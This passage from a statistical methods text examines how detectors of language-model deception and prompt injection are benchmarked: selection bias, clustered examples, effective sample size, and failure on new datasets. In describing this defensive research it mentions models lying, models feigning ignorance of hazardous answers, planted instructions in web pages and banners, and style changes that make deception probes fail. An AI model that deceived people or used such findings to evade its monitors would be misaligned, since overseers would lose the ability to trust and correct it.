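Choosing one detector before looking at the test data eliminates selection inflation. Al Zami and colleagues did this for the hidden datasets, which they analysed after the competition. Their detector compares a model's activations with two patterns, one that separates deceptive from honest role-play and one that separates questions the model can answer from questions nobody can. They fixed the protocol, including which version of the detector would count as the main result, before reading any test replies.

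The main version averaged 0.657, which would have placed 16th among the 30 entries. A secondary version, which used only the role-play pattern and also read the model's reasoning, averaged 0.799, which would have placed third. If Al Zami and colleagues had chosen the main version afterwards, they could have reported a result 0.142 higher. Because they fixed the choice beforehand, the lower score remains their main result, and the 0.799 now needs to be confirmed on new data.

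Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing a detector on one set of data and testing it on another. Suppose they have 400 labelled replies, half of them lies, and 16 detectors with AUROCs around 0.80. Choosing and testing on all 400 gives a standard error of 0.022 and a score up to about 0.04 too high. Choosing on 200 and testing on the other 200 removes the bias but raises the standard error to 0.031. Choosing on fewer replies also makes the researchers more likely to pick a detector that isn't the best.

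Nested cross-validation uses the data more fully. It works like ordinary five-fold cross-validation, except that in each round researchers also choose the detector using only the four training groups, usually by cross-validating within them. They then test only the chosen detector on the fifth group, so they never use the same example both to choose a detector and to test it.

With 16 designs and five groups at both levels, this takes about 400 training runs, which require little compute for probes but a lot for fine-tuned language models. Different rounds may also choose different designs, so the score describes the whole procedure of training and choosing, not any one detector. Its uncertainty is as hard to estimate as that of ordinary cross-validation. Natarajan and colleagues' probes would need almost no extra computation, because they are trained on separate facts and have already scored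 every test reply.

An independent party must build a hidden test and keep it secret, and the test guards against inflated results only while few people learn their scores. EleutherAI built a private substitute with 6,168 examples covering 28 kinds of deception after the leaderboard had become too coarse to separate its best methods. This set is much harder to overfit than two validation datasets, but it gradually becomes selection data too if a team keeps using it to choose between modules.

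Researchers use corrections for multiple comparisons to judge whether a difference is real. If they compare 16 detectors with a baseline and test each difference at the 5% level, they have up to a 56% chance of at least one false discovery when no real differences exist. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by 16, so a difference must be almost 3 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96, and keeping 80% power takes about 1.8 times as many examples. Holm's method applies that strict limit only to the strongest result and relaxes it step by step for the others, so it finds at least as many real differences with the same protection against false discoveries.

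These corrections leave the winning score as inflated as before. They also assume that researchers count every comparison, including the ones they tried and dropped.

Al Zami and colleagues scored 1,000 random directions in a model's activations on the same test data as their detectors, to see what a random choice would achieve. On one set of 139 lies, in which Llama denied knowing the answers to hazardous questions, 2.5% of the random directions had an AUROC above 0.926. Their role-play pattern scored 0.912 on that set, so the result was no evidence for the design.

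They ran a similar check on the ten roles they had added to an earlier version of this pattern. The additions raised its mean AUROC on five datasets from 0.798 to 0.899. But when they added randomly chosen roles to random patterns, about one in six of those patterns improved at least as much. An ordinary confidence interval for the improvement (0.089 to 0.112) did not reflect this, because it accounted only for the choice of test examples.

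Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) proposed a reusable holdout for researchers who have to consult the same test data many times. Researchers access the test set only through a program, which compares each detector's score on the training data with its score on the test data. If the two are close, the program returns only the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the test examples. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the test score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget of such answers. Once the budget is used up, the program stops answering.

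Dwork and colleagues tried this on data with random labels, so no classifier could truly beat 50%. Ordinary reuse of the test set made useless classifiers look clearly better than chance, while the program kept their reported accuracy close to 50%. The main drawback is the added noise, which has to be large enough to mask the influence of individual examples, so the method works best with many thousands of them. On a set of 400 replies, the noise could easily be larger than the differences that leading teams want to measure.

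## Correlated examples and the effective sample size

Many detector benchmarks break the assumption that test examples are independent, because researchers produce examples in groups. Examples in the same group, or cluster, share an origin and so tend to be detected or missed together. A score from 1,000 examples in 40 clusters is usually less precise, and sometimes much less precise, than a score from 1,000 unrelated examples.

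Clusters often come from templates. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, tested a probe for prompt injection by planting instructions in recordings of web-browsing tasks. For each type of attack, they used only 15 combinations of wording and position. If the probe misses one wording, it will probably miss that wording on many pages. *Beyond Detection* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models recognise social engineering, has 20 basic scenarios with several variants of each. Perrone and Romano's rewritten texts come in groups of four that share a human original.

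Researchers also sample several replies to one prompt, or count each turn of a conversation as a separate example. A probe can score every token, which gives 10,000 scores from only 50 replies of 200 tokens each.

### The design effect

Suppose a test has K clusters of m examples each, for a total of n = Km examples. Each example has a result, such as 1 if the detector is right and 0 if it is wrong, with variance σ². The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, is the correlation between two results from the same cluster. Results from different clusters are independent.

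The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. One cluster has m variances of σ² and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ², so the variance of its total is

mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ].

Adding up K independent clusters multiplies this by K. Dividing the total by n to get the mean divides the variance by n². Since Km = n, the variance of the mean is

(σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

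The first factor is the variance for independent examples. The second is the design effect, a term from survey statistics, where interviewers often question several people in one household. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent examples that would give the same precision:

effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

With 25 examples per cluster and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4. A test set of 1,000 examples then has an effective sample size of about 294, or 29% of the nominal count. If the detector catches 80% of 1,000 lies clustered this way, the standard error is 2.3 percentage points, compared with 1.3 if the lies were independent.

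Even a ρ of 0.1 reflects quite large differences between clusters. For right-or-wrong results, ρ is the variance of the clusters' true rates divided by p(1 − p), where p is the overall rate. If a detector catches 80% of lies overall and ρ is 0.1, the standard deviation of its true catch rate across templates is √(0.1 × 0.16), or about 13 percentage points.

The table shows the effective size of a test with 1,000 examples.

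| Examples per cluster | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 962 | 714 | 333 |
| 25 | 806 | 294 | 77 |
| 100 | 503 | 92 | 20 |

Adding examples to the same clusters soon helps very little. With K clusters and a within-cluster correlation of ρ, the effective sample size approaches K/ρ as the number of examples per cluster grows. For 40 templates and a ρ of 0.1, the limit is 400. The effective sample size is 294 with 25 examples per template, 367 with 100, and 396 with 1,000, which is 40,000 examples in total.

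### Measured correlations

De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *DiagnosticIQ*, measured the effect in a benchmark on industrial maintenance. Each question describes the state of a machine, such as a chiller, and asks which fault or repair fits it. They generated 5,180 of the questions from 118 expert-written rules, about 45 per rule. Across 30 language models, they report within-rule correlations of 0.872 to 0.914, which reduce the effective sample size to between 127 and 133.

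Claude Opus 4.6 also lost its apparent lead once the analysis allowed for the clusters. It had a small but clear lead in a rating based on head-to-head results, with intervals that treated the questions as independent. When De Silva and colleagues compared the models' accuracy rule by rule, no two of the four closest leading models differed significantly. For the top two, the p-value (the probability of a gap at least this large between equally good models) was 0.51. A question-level test of the same gap gave 0.15, so the evidence for a lead in accuracy was weak even without allowing for the clusters.

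The reported correlations are probably too high. At 75% accuracy, a ρ of 0.9 would require a model's accuracy to have a standard deviation of about 0.41 across rules, with most rules near 0% or 100%. De Silva and colleagues report an average standard deviation of 0.222, which implies a ρ of about 0.2 and an effective sample size of about 500. Consistent with this, their rule-level intervals are 3.2 times as wide as the question-level ones, so the design effect is about 3.2², or 10, rather than the 40 in the paper. The published 0.9 may instead be the reliability of a rule's average over 45 questions. The finding about the top models still stands, because it comes from comparing them rule by rule.

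Examples in a cluster can be highly correlated even if they don't influence each other. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, analysed records of two language models that attempted each maths problem up to 10,000 times. The attempts were made independently, but some problems are much harder than others, so two attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. Across two benchmarks, ρ was between 0.41 and 0.61. Therefore, 10,000 attempts at one problem give about as much information about a model's accuracy on such problems as single attempts at two different problems. In a worked example with ρ = 0.5, 256 attempts per problem also give about as much information as two single attempts at different problems, and an interval calculated as if the 256 were uncorrelated would be about 11 times too narrow.

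Neither of these studies tested detectors, and papers on detectors rarely seem to report ρ. One exception is *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026), which studied language models that check an AI agent's actions in advance. There, ρ ranged from 0 to 0.60, but the clusters were so small that 31 examples were still equivalent to at least 21 independent ones. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports a similar measurement for language models that classified each item ten times. On one benchmark, ρ was between 0.50 and 0.93, so the ten answers were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

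Clustering has no effect if almost every cluster contains a single example. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) studies people's votes between pairs of chatbot replies. Prompts rarely repeat in that data, and accounting for the repeats left the typical variance unchanged to three decimal places.

### Standard errors for clustered data

Researchers can allow for clusters without knowing ρ by calculating a clustered standard error, which adds up the deviations from the overall mean within each cluster before squaring them. For example, a detector is tested on four templates with five lies each and catches 5, 5, 4 and 2 of them, or 80% overall. The average is four per template, so the deviations are +1, +1, 0 and −2, and their squares sum to 6. Dividing 6 by 20² and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.12, compared with 0.09 from the usual formula. Miller recommends clustered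 standard errors for language model tests and found one that was three times the usual figure.

For AUROC and other metrics that aren't simple averages, researchers often resample whole clusters. They draw K clusters at random with replacement, keep every example in each one, and recalculate the metric. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas, resampling 200 groups of related comparisons instead of the 1,200 individual comparisons widened the intervals by 11 to 27% but did not change the models' ranking. The same method can compare two detectors. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) applies each draw to both, so the comparison stays paired.

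A formula for AUROC, which Nancy Obuchowski published in 1997, extends DeLong's method to clusters. It starts from the shares that DeLong's method calculates, one for each example. The calculation then has three steps:

1. Subtract the AUROC from every share. Divide the result by the number of positives if the example is positive, or by the number of negatives if it is negative.
2. Add up these values within each cluster.
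3. Square the cluster totals and add them together.

This gives the squared standard error, apart from small corrections for the number of clusters. If a cluster contains both positives and negatives, their values can reinforce each other or cancel out.

Clustering sometimes adds very little uncertainty to an AUROC. Li and colleagues' test set had 20 recordings, with about 200 ordinary steps and 20 steps with a planted instruction. When the instruction was in the text description of the page, the probe's AUROC was 0.705. Resampling whole recordings gave an interval from 0.600 to 0.818. Hanley and McNeil's formula, which ignores the clusters, gives a slightly wider interval, from 0.57 to 0.84. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 20 planted instructions, which were each in a different recording.

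But the planted instructions are also clustered by template. Li and colleagues point out that their intervals account only for the choice of test recordings, not the choice of templates. An interval for performance on new wordings would probably be wider.

### Too few clusters

All of these methods estimate how much clusters vary from the clusters in the test, so they are unreliable when the test has few clusters. If the cluster totals are roughly normally distributed, a variance estimated from K of them has a relative standard error of about √(2/(K − 1)), which is 82% for four clusters, 32% for 20 and 14% for 100.

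The estimated variance also tends to be too low. A common remedy is to multiply it by K/(K − 1) and to replace 1.96 with a larger value from the t distribution. For the four templates above, this raises the standard error to 0.14 and the multiplier to 3.18, so the interval extends 45 points either side of the measured 80%. An interval this wide is almost useless, but a narrower one would understate the uncertainty.

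Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated tests of a text classifier on several texts from each of 5 to 50 people. The classifier was right 90% of the time on average, but its accuracy varied between people with a standard deviation of 10 points, which gives a ρ of about 0.1. With about 30 texts per person and fewer than 20 people, 95% intervals computed by resampling people, keeping each person's texts together, contained the true accuracy less than 90% of the time. Even with 50 people, they contained it less than 95% of the time.

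Two other methods did better. One uses the effective sample size in a Wilson interval or a similar interval, after reducing it further to account for the small number of people, by about 12% for 20 people and about half for five. The other resamples people, then resamples each chosen person's texts. It also adds an invented person with one correct and one incorrect result, so that the interval doesn't become too narrow when the classifier makes few mistakes. With 20 people and 30 texts each, both methods' intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time, but Anglin found that the second method's intervals were needlessly wide when each person had only about three texts.

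A test with no errors gives no information about ρ. By the rule of three, a detector that raises no false alarms on 3,000 independent harmless prompts probably has a false positive rate below 0.1%. If the prompts instead come from 30 templates, and the detector always flags either all of a template's prompts or none, the test is equivalent to 30 independent examples and the upper limit is about 10%. The results would look the same in both cases, so researchers need other evidence, such as earlier tests with some false alarms, to judge which limit is closer to the truth.

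### When clusters need a correction

Correlation within clusters doesn't always make the usual standard error wrong. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2022) argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* that the right standard error depends on how researchers obtained the data and what they want to estimate.

For instance, a company with five large customers might draw 1,000 replies at random from last month's logs. Each customer has its own system prompt, so a detector's results will be correlated within customers. But the logs cover all five customers, so the usual standard error is right for the detector's performance on last month's replies. A clustered standard error could be far too large. If the company wants to predict performance for new customers, it needs to allow for clustering, and five clusters are too few to do this well.

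The same 1,000 test results could serve either purpose, so the right standard error can't be determined from the results alone. The same is true of Bay and Yearick's repeated attempts. For estimating a model's accuracy on one fixed set of problems, the 10,000 attempts at each problem are close to independent and would give a very precise figure. When the problems stand for a larger population, the 10,000 attempts at each problem count as only about two independent ones.

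Abadie and colleagues show how much the choice can matter with a US census sample of 2.6 million people. They estimated how much more people with some college education earn. Clustering by state raised the standard error from 0.0012 to 0.0269. Their own method, which accounts for the data covering every state, gave 0.0035.

A benchmark may also cover many but not all of the relevant clusters. The variance of a mean has two parts, ρσ²/K from the choice of clusters and (1 − ρ)σ²/n from the choice of examples within them. If the test includes a randomly chosen share q of the relevant clusters, the first part is multiplied by 1 − q. The table applies this to 40 templates with 25 examples each and a ρ of 0.1.

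| Templates that matter | Effective sample size |
|---|---|
| A very large number | 294 |
| 50 | 714 |
| Only the 40 in the test | 1,111 |

The last figure is higher than the nominal 1,000 because the test has exactly 25 examples per template. In a simple random sample, some templates would by chance appear more often than others.

### Matched examples

Correlation can make comparisons more precise. A benchmark might include one honest and one deceptive reply to each prompt to measure how much higher a detector scores the deceptive ones. Some prompts raise both scores, perhaps because the topic sounds suspicious, and subtracting one score from the other cancels this shared effect. If each score has variance σ² and the two have correlation r, the difference has variance 2σ²(1 − r), compared with 2σ² for unrelated replies. With r = 0.5, 100 matched pairs measure the average difference as precisely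 as 200 honest and 200 deceptive replies to unrelated prompts.

The same can happen with AUROC. In the first section's table of ten replies, most of the uncertainty comes from honest reply B, which scored 0.90. Suppose that B and lie A, which scored 0.95, answer the same prompt, and that C and F, D and G, E and H, and I and J are also pairs. DeLong's method, which treats the replies as independent, gives a standard error of 0.13. Obuchowski's gives 0.10, because the prompt that produced B's high score also produced A's. (Ten replies are too few for either figure to be reliable.)

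Li and colleagues made two copies of each of 20 screenshots, adding a banner with a malicious instruction to one and a similar banner with a harmless instruction to the other. Across all 40 images, the probe's AUROC was only 0.718, with an interval from 0.585 to 0.867, but the malicious version scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. If the pairs were independent and the probe couldn't tell the versions apart, the probability of a result this lopsided would be less than 1 in 1,000. The true probability is higher because the harmless banners had only five different wordings, so the pairs were clustered by wording and not fully independent.

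Matching requires each cluster to contain both classes. If some system prompts in a benchmark produce only lies and others only honest replies, differences between the prompts do not cancel out but instead add to the uncertainty of the comparison.

Comparisons between systems are also more precise when every system answers the same prompts. *Who Gets Named* (2026) studies how often language models name individual people in their answers. With 20 answers per prompt and a ρ of 0.258, its 2,400 answers are only as informative as 407 independent ones for comparing different kinds of prompts. But each model answered every prompt, so the correlation makes comparisons between models more precise, and dividing the sample size by the design effect would be a mistake there.

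Some correlation can remain in the differences between two systems. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) measured this for nine pairs of language models with neighbouring ranks on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test with about 859 questions in each of 14 subjects. The median ρ was only 0.001, but the clusters are so large that the median design effect was 1.88. For one pair, the design effect was 31.5, because the gap between the two models came mainly from a few subjects. With only 14 clusters, these estimates are quite uncertain.

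### Choosing the number of examples per cluster

A new cluster usually costs more than another example in an existing one, because someone has to write a new template or design a new scenario. Let each cluster cost C and each example c, so that a budget of B pays for K = B/(C + cm) clusters. The variance of the mean is σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/m]/K. Substituting for K gives

(σ²/B) × (C + cm) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m].

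Multiplying out the brackets leaves two terms that depend on m: cρm, which grows with m, and C(1 − ρ)/m, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so the best number of examples per cluster is

m = √[(C/c) × (1 − ρ)/ρ].

If a new template costs as much as 20 examples and ρ is 0.2, this is √(20 × 4), or about 9. The table compares ways to spend a budget equal to the cost of 2,900 examples.

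| Examples per template | Templates | Total examples | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 138 | 138 | 138 |
| 5 | 116 | 580 | 322 |
| 9 | 100 | 900 | 346 |
| 20 | 72 | 1,440 | 300 |
| 50 | 41 | 2,050 | 190 |

The test with 2,050 examples is much less precise than the one with 900. Using 5 to 20 examples per template is nearly as good as using 9, so a rough guess at ρ is enough.

A small pilot test can supply that guess. The standard estimate is

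ρ = (B − W) / [B + (m − 1)W],

where B now stands for the variance of the cluster averages multiplied by m, and W for the average variance within clusters. For the four templates with 5, 5, 4 and 2 lies caught out of five, B is 0.40 and W is 0.125, so the estimate is 0.275/0.90, or about 0.31. An estimate from four clusters is very uncertain, and it can even be negative, in which case researchers usually treat it as zero.

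The best number of examples per template rises as examples become cheaper relative to templates. If a language model can write 1,000 examples for the cost of one new template, and ρ is still 0.2, the best number is about 63. Those 63 examples are worth 4.7 independent ones, and adding more from the same template could never raise this above five.

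## Why a large benchmark can overstate performance on new data

Researchers can use a detector's benchmark score to support two claims. One is that the detector will do about as well on new examples from the benchmark's datasets. The other is that it will do about as well on a dataset someone else built. A company choosing a detector usually needs the second claim, because its users' conversations don't come from the benchmark's datasets.

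A random split tests a detector only on new examples from the datasets it was trained on. Suppose a researcher pools ten datasets, shuffles the examples, trains on 80% of them and tests on the rest. Every dataset then appears in both the training and test sets. If the attacks in one dataset are all in capital letters, the detector can learn to flag capitals and will then do well on that dataset's test examples. A larger pool of examples from the same ten datasets would make the score more precise without revealing that the detector relies on capitals.

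Stricter splits between training and test data remove part of the overstatement. *Gate AI* (2026) describes a detector scored on 12,111 examples from 16 public benchmarks. The main results use a random split, but a second split keeps near-duplicates, and prompts derived from the same original, together in either the training set or the test set. The difference between the two scores shows how much the detector gained from training on close copies of the test prompts. But even the second split puts examples from every benchmark in both sets, so its score may still overstate performance on data from a new source.

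Published scores can also come from test data that resembles the developers' own training data. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) re-evaluates prompt-injection detectors and measures this overlap directly. It notes that developers of the newest open detectors report results on their own test sets or on ones derived from AgentDojo, a test environment for AI agents.

A leave-one-dataset-out test addresses the second claim. With ten datasets, researchers train ten detectors, each on nine of the datasets, and test each detector on the dataset left out of its training.

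### One set of prompts, two tests

Max Fomin, who wrote *When Benchmarks Lie*, works at Zenity, a security vendor. Fomin trained linear probes to recognise malicious prompts, using the pool of 18 datasets and about 105,000 prompts from the first section. Fomin evaluated the probes with five-fold cross-validation and a leave-one-dataset-out test. Two of the datasets share a system prompt, so Fomin merged them, leaving 17.

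| Language model | AUROC in cross-validation | AUROC in leave-one-dataset-out test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin reports gaps of 8.0 to 16.5 points (the rounded scores for the smallest model give 16.9). For Llama, the share of pairs the probe ranks wrongly rises from 0.4% to 8.8%.

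The figures in the second column may be somewhat too low. Each dataset's scores come from a different probe, and the pooled AUROC compares scores across all 17 datasets. If one probe tends to give higher scores than another, the pooled figure falls even if each probe ranks the examples in its own dataset well.

Accuracy on single datasets doesn't have this problem. Six of the datasets have official test sets, on which Fomin measured the accuracy of a probe trained on other prompts from the same datasets. The last column shows the accuracy of a probe trained without any data from that dataset.

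| Dataset | Prompts in official test set | Accuracy with training on this dataset | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | 27,728 | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | 10,000 | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | 5,000 | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | 4,000 | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard | 2,060 | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset | 116 | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The two accuracies for each dataset were measured on different prompts, so the small gaps in the last two rows mean little. The other gaps are far too large to be chance. Mosscap has the largest test set, which makes its 99.5% extremely precise, but that figure is 20 percentage points above the probe's accuracy when it was trained without Mosscap.

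### Recognising the dataset instead of the attack

Fomin also trained a classifier to predict which dataset a prompt came from. It was right 89.1% of the time using the same activations as the probes, and 96.6% of the time using sparse autoencoder features. These features re-express the activations as a much longer list, with only a few active at once.

In this benchmark, a prompt's label can usually be predicted from its dataset. Eleven of the 17 datasets are entirely malicious or entirely harmless, and they contain 61% of the prompts. Two more are over 90% malicious. A classifier that always identified the dataset, and scored each prompt only by the share of malicious prompts in that dataset, would have a pooled AUROC of about 0.974. A cross-validation score of 0.996 is therefore weak evidence that a probe can detect attacks.

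The probes clearly learned something more general, since 0.912 on unseen datasets is far above chance. The single-class datasets don't explain the whole gap, because accuracy on five datasets that mix malicious and harmless prompts was still 12.5 points lower on average in the leave-one-dataset-out test. Fomin identified 14 sparse autoencoder features that seemed to depend on particular datasets. Removing them changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information, so Fomin does not claim that these 14 features cause the gap.

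Seven standard fixes failed to close the gap. They included changing the weight of each dataset in training, balancing the classes, and penalising a detector for using information that identifies the dataset. Overall performance changed by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. The worst result came from deleting the 16 directions in the activations that best distinguished the datasets. This raised accuracy by 21.4 points on one dataset of email attacks but lowered it by 34.4 points on one of attacks hidden in tool outputs. Deleting 16 random directions had almost no effect. Some of the information that identifies a dataset therefore seems to be useful for recognising attacks too, although Fomin did not try every setting of these methods.

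Fomin's employer sells security products, which is a reason to be cautious about the paper's comparison of its probes with other companies' detectors. This matters less for the main finding, which makes Fomin's own probes look worse.

### What 105,000 prompts are worth

Fomin gives a 95% interval of 0.911 to 0.915 for the pooled AUROC of 0.912, but it accounts only for the choice of prompts. The Llama probe's accuracy on each unseen dataset shows how much the choice of datasets matters.

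| Dataset | Prompts | Malicious | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 400 | 100% | 42.8% |
| Yanismiraoui | 1,034 | 100% | 55.8% |
| BIPIA | 15,000 | 95% | 63.1% |
| Jayavibhav | 10,000 | 50% | 69.1% |
| LLMail | 9,998 | 100% | 71.4% |
| Deepset | 546 | 37% | 77.7% |
| Qualifire | 5,000 | 40% | 77.8% |
| WildJailbreak | 2,210 | 91% | 78.6% |
| Mosscap | 10,114 | 100% | 79.4% |
| Enron | 10,000 | 0% | 82.6% |
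| AdvBench | 520 | 100% | 90.8% |
| 10k Prompts | 9,924 | 0% | 92.4% |
| SoftAge | 1,001 | 0% | 95.1% |
| SafeGuard | 8,236 | 30% | 96.7% |
| OpenOrca | 9,997 | 0% | 98.0% |
| InjecAgent | 1,054 | 100% | 98.9% |
| Dolly | 10,000 | 0% | 99.6% |

An estimate of the average accuracy on datasets of this general kind treats each dataset as one observation. The 17 accuracies have a mean of 80.6% and a standard deviation of 16.4 points, so the standard error of the mean is 16.4/√17, or about 4.0 points. With 17 observations, the t distribution gives a multiplier of 2.12 instead of 1.96. The 95% interval is therefore 80.6% ± 8.4 points, or about 72% to 89%.

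If all 105,000 prompts were independent, the interval would extend only 0.2 points either way. The number of independent prompts that would give a standard error of 4.0 points is

n = 0.806 × 0.194 / 0.0398² ≈ 100.

The 105,000 prompts provide about as much information about performance on new datasets as 100 independent prompts would. This reduction is due to the design effect, with 17 clusters averaging about 6,200 prompts each. The narrow interval is still right for estimating how the probes would do on more prompts from the same 17 datasets.

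A company that wants to know how a probe will do on its own data needs a wider range still. The interval from 72% to 89% is for an average over many datasets, and one new dataset can be far from the average. A prediction interval for a single new dataset adds the spread between datasets to the uncertainty of the mean. It extends

2.12 × 16.4 × √(1 + 1/17) ≈ 36 points

either way, so it runs from about 45% to the maximum of 100%. The formula assumes normally distributed accuracies, which these are not, but a simpler argument gives a similar answer. If the new dataset is drawn in the same way as the other 17, it is equally likely to take any of the 18 places in the ranking, so there is a 1 in 18 chance that its accuracy will be below 42.8%.

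These calculations treat the 17 datasets as a random sample of the datasets people might build, but Fomin chose them from public sources. The 17 probes also share most of their training data, so their results are somewhat dependent on one another.

Accuracy also means different things depending on the dataset: it is the true positive rate on a wholly malicious dataset and the true negative rate on a wholly harmless one. The average of 80.6% therefore depends partly on how many datasets of each type the benchmark contains. On the six wholly malicious datasets, the probe caught 73% of attacks on average, with an interval of ±22 points. On the five wholly harmless ones, the false positive rate averaged 6.5% but ranged from 0.4% to 17.4%. On BIPIA, the probe's accuracy was 63.1%, whereas always answering "malicious" would be right 95% of the time.

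The results for a dataset also vary with the language model, so a dataset that is easy for one model's probe may be hard for another's. Probes using Llama-3.1-8B's activations caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, but probes using Qwen-3.5-2B's caught none.

### Probes for other properties

Similar drops occur in tasks other than detecting malicious prompts. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained five types of probe to recognise high-stakes situations, in which a model's actions could have serious real-world consequences. The training data were short user prompts written by GPT-4o. The probes had AUROCs of 0.885 to 0.996 on 1,000 held-out prompts of the same kind. On 2,984 real conversations between people and AI assistants, every probe's AUROC was 0.20 to 0.28 lower.

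The probe that did best on the held-out prompts scored 0.996 on them (95% interval 0.99 to 1.00) and 0.755 on the second test (0.74 to 0.77). Both scores were precise, but neither could have been used to predict the other. At a 1% false positive rate, the probe caught 94.4% of high-stakes prompts in the first test and 7.3% of high-stakes conversations in the second.

Bajwa and Poesio found smaller drops on data that resembled the training data. They trained deception probes on facts that a model stated under an honest or a deceptive instruction. One probe had an AUROC of 1.000 on held-out facts and 0.974 on AI Liar, where, as in the training data, the honest and deceptive replies are identical and only the instructions differ. Its AUROC was 0.706 on a role-play dataset where the replies differ. The drops may also depend on the model. Bajwa and Poesio used an 8-billion-parameter model, and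 they note that earlier researchers reached about 0.96 on the same real conversations with a 70-billion-parameter model.

Some probes do worse than chance on new data. After Aletheia's Quest, EleutherAI tested five of its linear probes on the 28 kinds of deception in the test set it had built during the competition. Each probe did very well on some kinds but scored significantly below an AUROC of 0.5 on at least one, which means it tended to rate honest replies as more deceptive than lies.

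Luck could explain some of these reversals. Five probes and 28 kinds of deception give up to 140 comparisons. If the true AUROC were 0.5 in all of them, three or four would still fall significantly below 0.5 in a standard test. EleutherAI doesn't say whether it corrected for multiple comparisons.

But at least one reversal in the competition was too large to be luck. A baseline probe supplied by the organisers had an AUROC of 0.854 on the Iris dataset when the suspect was a Qwen model, and only 0.338 when it was a Gemma model. With 400 replies, 0.338 is about six standard errors below chance.

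EleutherAI's explanation is that probes pick up real signals of lying, but that the same signal can mean something different in another context. Its final white-box entry therefore used a probe only if the transcript included tool use and the judge found no factual claims it could check.

### Style shifts and varied training

Kumar tested whether a change of style alone could make deception probes fail. The probes were trained on Gemma models' answers to factual questions, which the models had been instructed to answer either honestly or falsely. Kumar then told the models to answer in one of eight styles, such as a pirate's or a robot's, and collected 200 honest and 200 deceptive replies in each style.

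The probe for the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, had an AUROC of 0.993 on ordinary replies but averaged 0.485 across the eight styles. The probe for a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 0.759 across the styles. Kumar suggests that the larger model followed the style instructions more faithfully, which removed more of the cues the probe relied on.

Kumar then added replies in four of the styles to the training data and tested the probes on the other four. For the largest model, the average AUROC on the unseen styles was 0.983, up from 0.485. Part of this improvement came from switching to a different layer of the model, where a probe trained only on ordinary replies already averaged 0.921 on the unseen styles. At that layer, training on the extra styles raised the average by 0.062, but this removed more than three quarters of the remaining ranking errors.

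Variety of style doesn't guarantee that a probe will transfer to other types of deception. In a separate test without the extra styles, a probe trained on the 27-billion-parameter model's instructed false answers had an AUROC of 1.000 on answers of that kind, but 0.147 on replies in which the model contradicted its own beliefs. Kumar retrained probes at the layer that worked best for the new data, but this did not help on average.

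### False alarms on unfamiliar prompts

A detector's false positive rate can rise on new data even when it still catches most attacks. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) trained prompt-injection detectors on 27,093 prompts. The best one had an F1 of 0.988 on held-out data and flagged 1.2% of 1,848 harmless prompts. Its false positive rate on such prompts was probably between 0.8% and 1.9%, by the Wilson formula.

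They then collected 872 harmless prompts from three public collections, choosing ones that mention topics such as security or system prompts. The detector flagged 31% of them. Raising the threshold helped only a little. The lowest false positive rate the detector could reach on them with an F1 of at least 0.95 was 22.6%, averaged over five training runs.

Shire and Kim chose prompts that were likely to cause false alarms, so this is not an estimate for ordinary traffic. Two of the three collections had also contributed paraphrased prompts to the training data, so unfamiliar sources can't fully explain the increase. But a company whose customers work in computer security might see many prompts like these test prompts, and it couldn't predict the increase in false alarms from the 1.2% figure.

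Shire and Kim added harmless prompts written to look like attacks to the training data. This nearly eliminated false alarms on test prompts written in a similar way, but many false alarms on prompts from the public collections remained, no matter how many of the written prompts they added. They did not test whether adding prompts more like those in the public collections would work.

Each new language model raises the same problem for detecting machine-written text. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) tests detectors on two collections, one of 46,726 human and ChatGPT texts and one of 30,000 human and Mistral texts. It then tests them on text from five language models that were not in the training data. Even with familiar models, a change in how people use them can affect detection. In Perrone and Romano's benchmark, for example, FastDetectGPT missed most of the human text that models had rewritten.

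Attempts to detect human lies on video have had similar difficulties. *SVC 2025* (Lin, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in which teams trained detectors on courtroom and laboratory recordings, then applied them to other datasets. The best of 21 teams reached 62.4% accuracy in the final phase. The paper doesn't describe the final test data, so it is unclear how much better this is than always giving the more common answer.

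### Adding sources instead of examples

Large benchmarks are often large because they combine many sources, and this does help somewhat. Kumar's extra styles improved results on styles the probes had not seen, and *When Benchmarks Lie* reports similar evidence. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of direct requests for harmful content. When Fomin left out only one of them at a time, accuracy on the two averaged 71.1%. Leaving out both lowered it to 44.6%, so a second source of the same type of attack added 26.5 points.

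Training on related datasets doesn't always help. Accuracy on LLMail, a dataset of attacks hidden in emails, rose by 9.9 points when Fomin also removed the two other datasets of hidden attacks from training.

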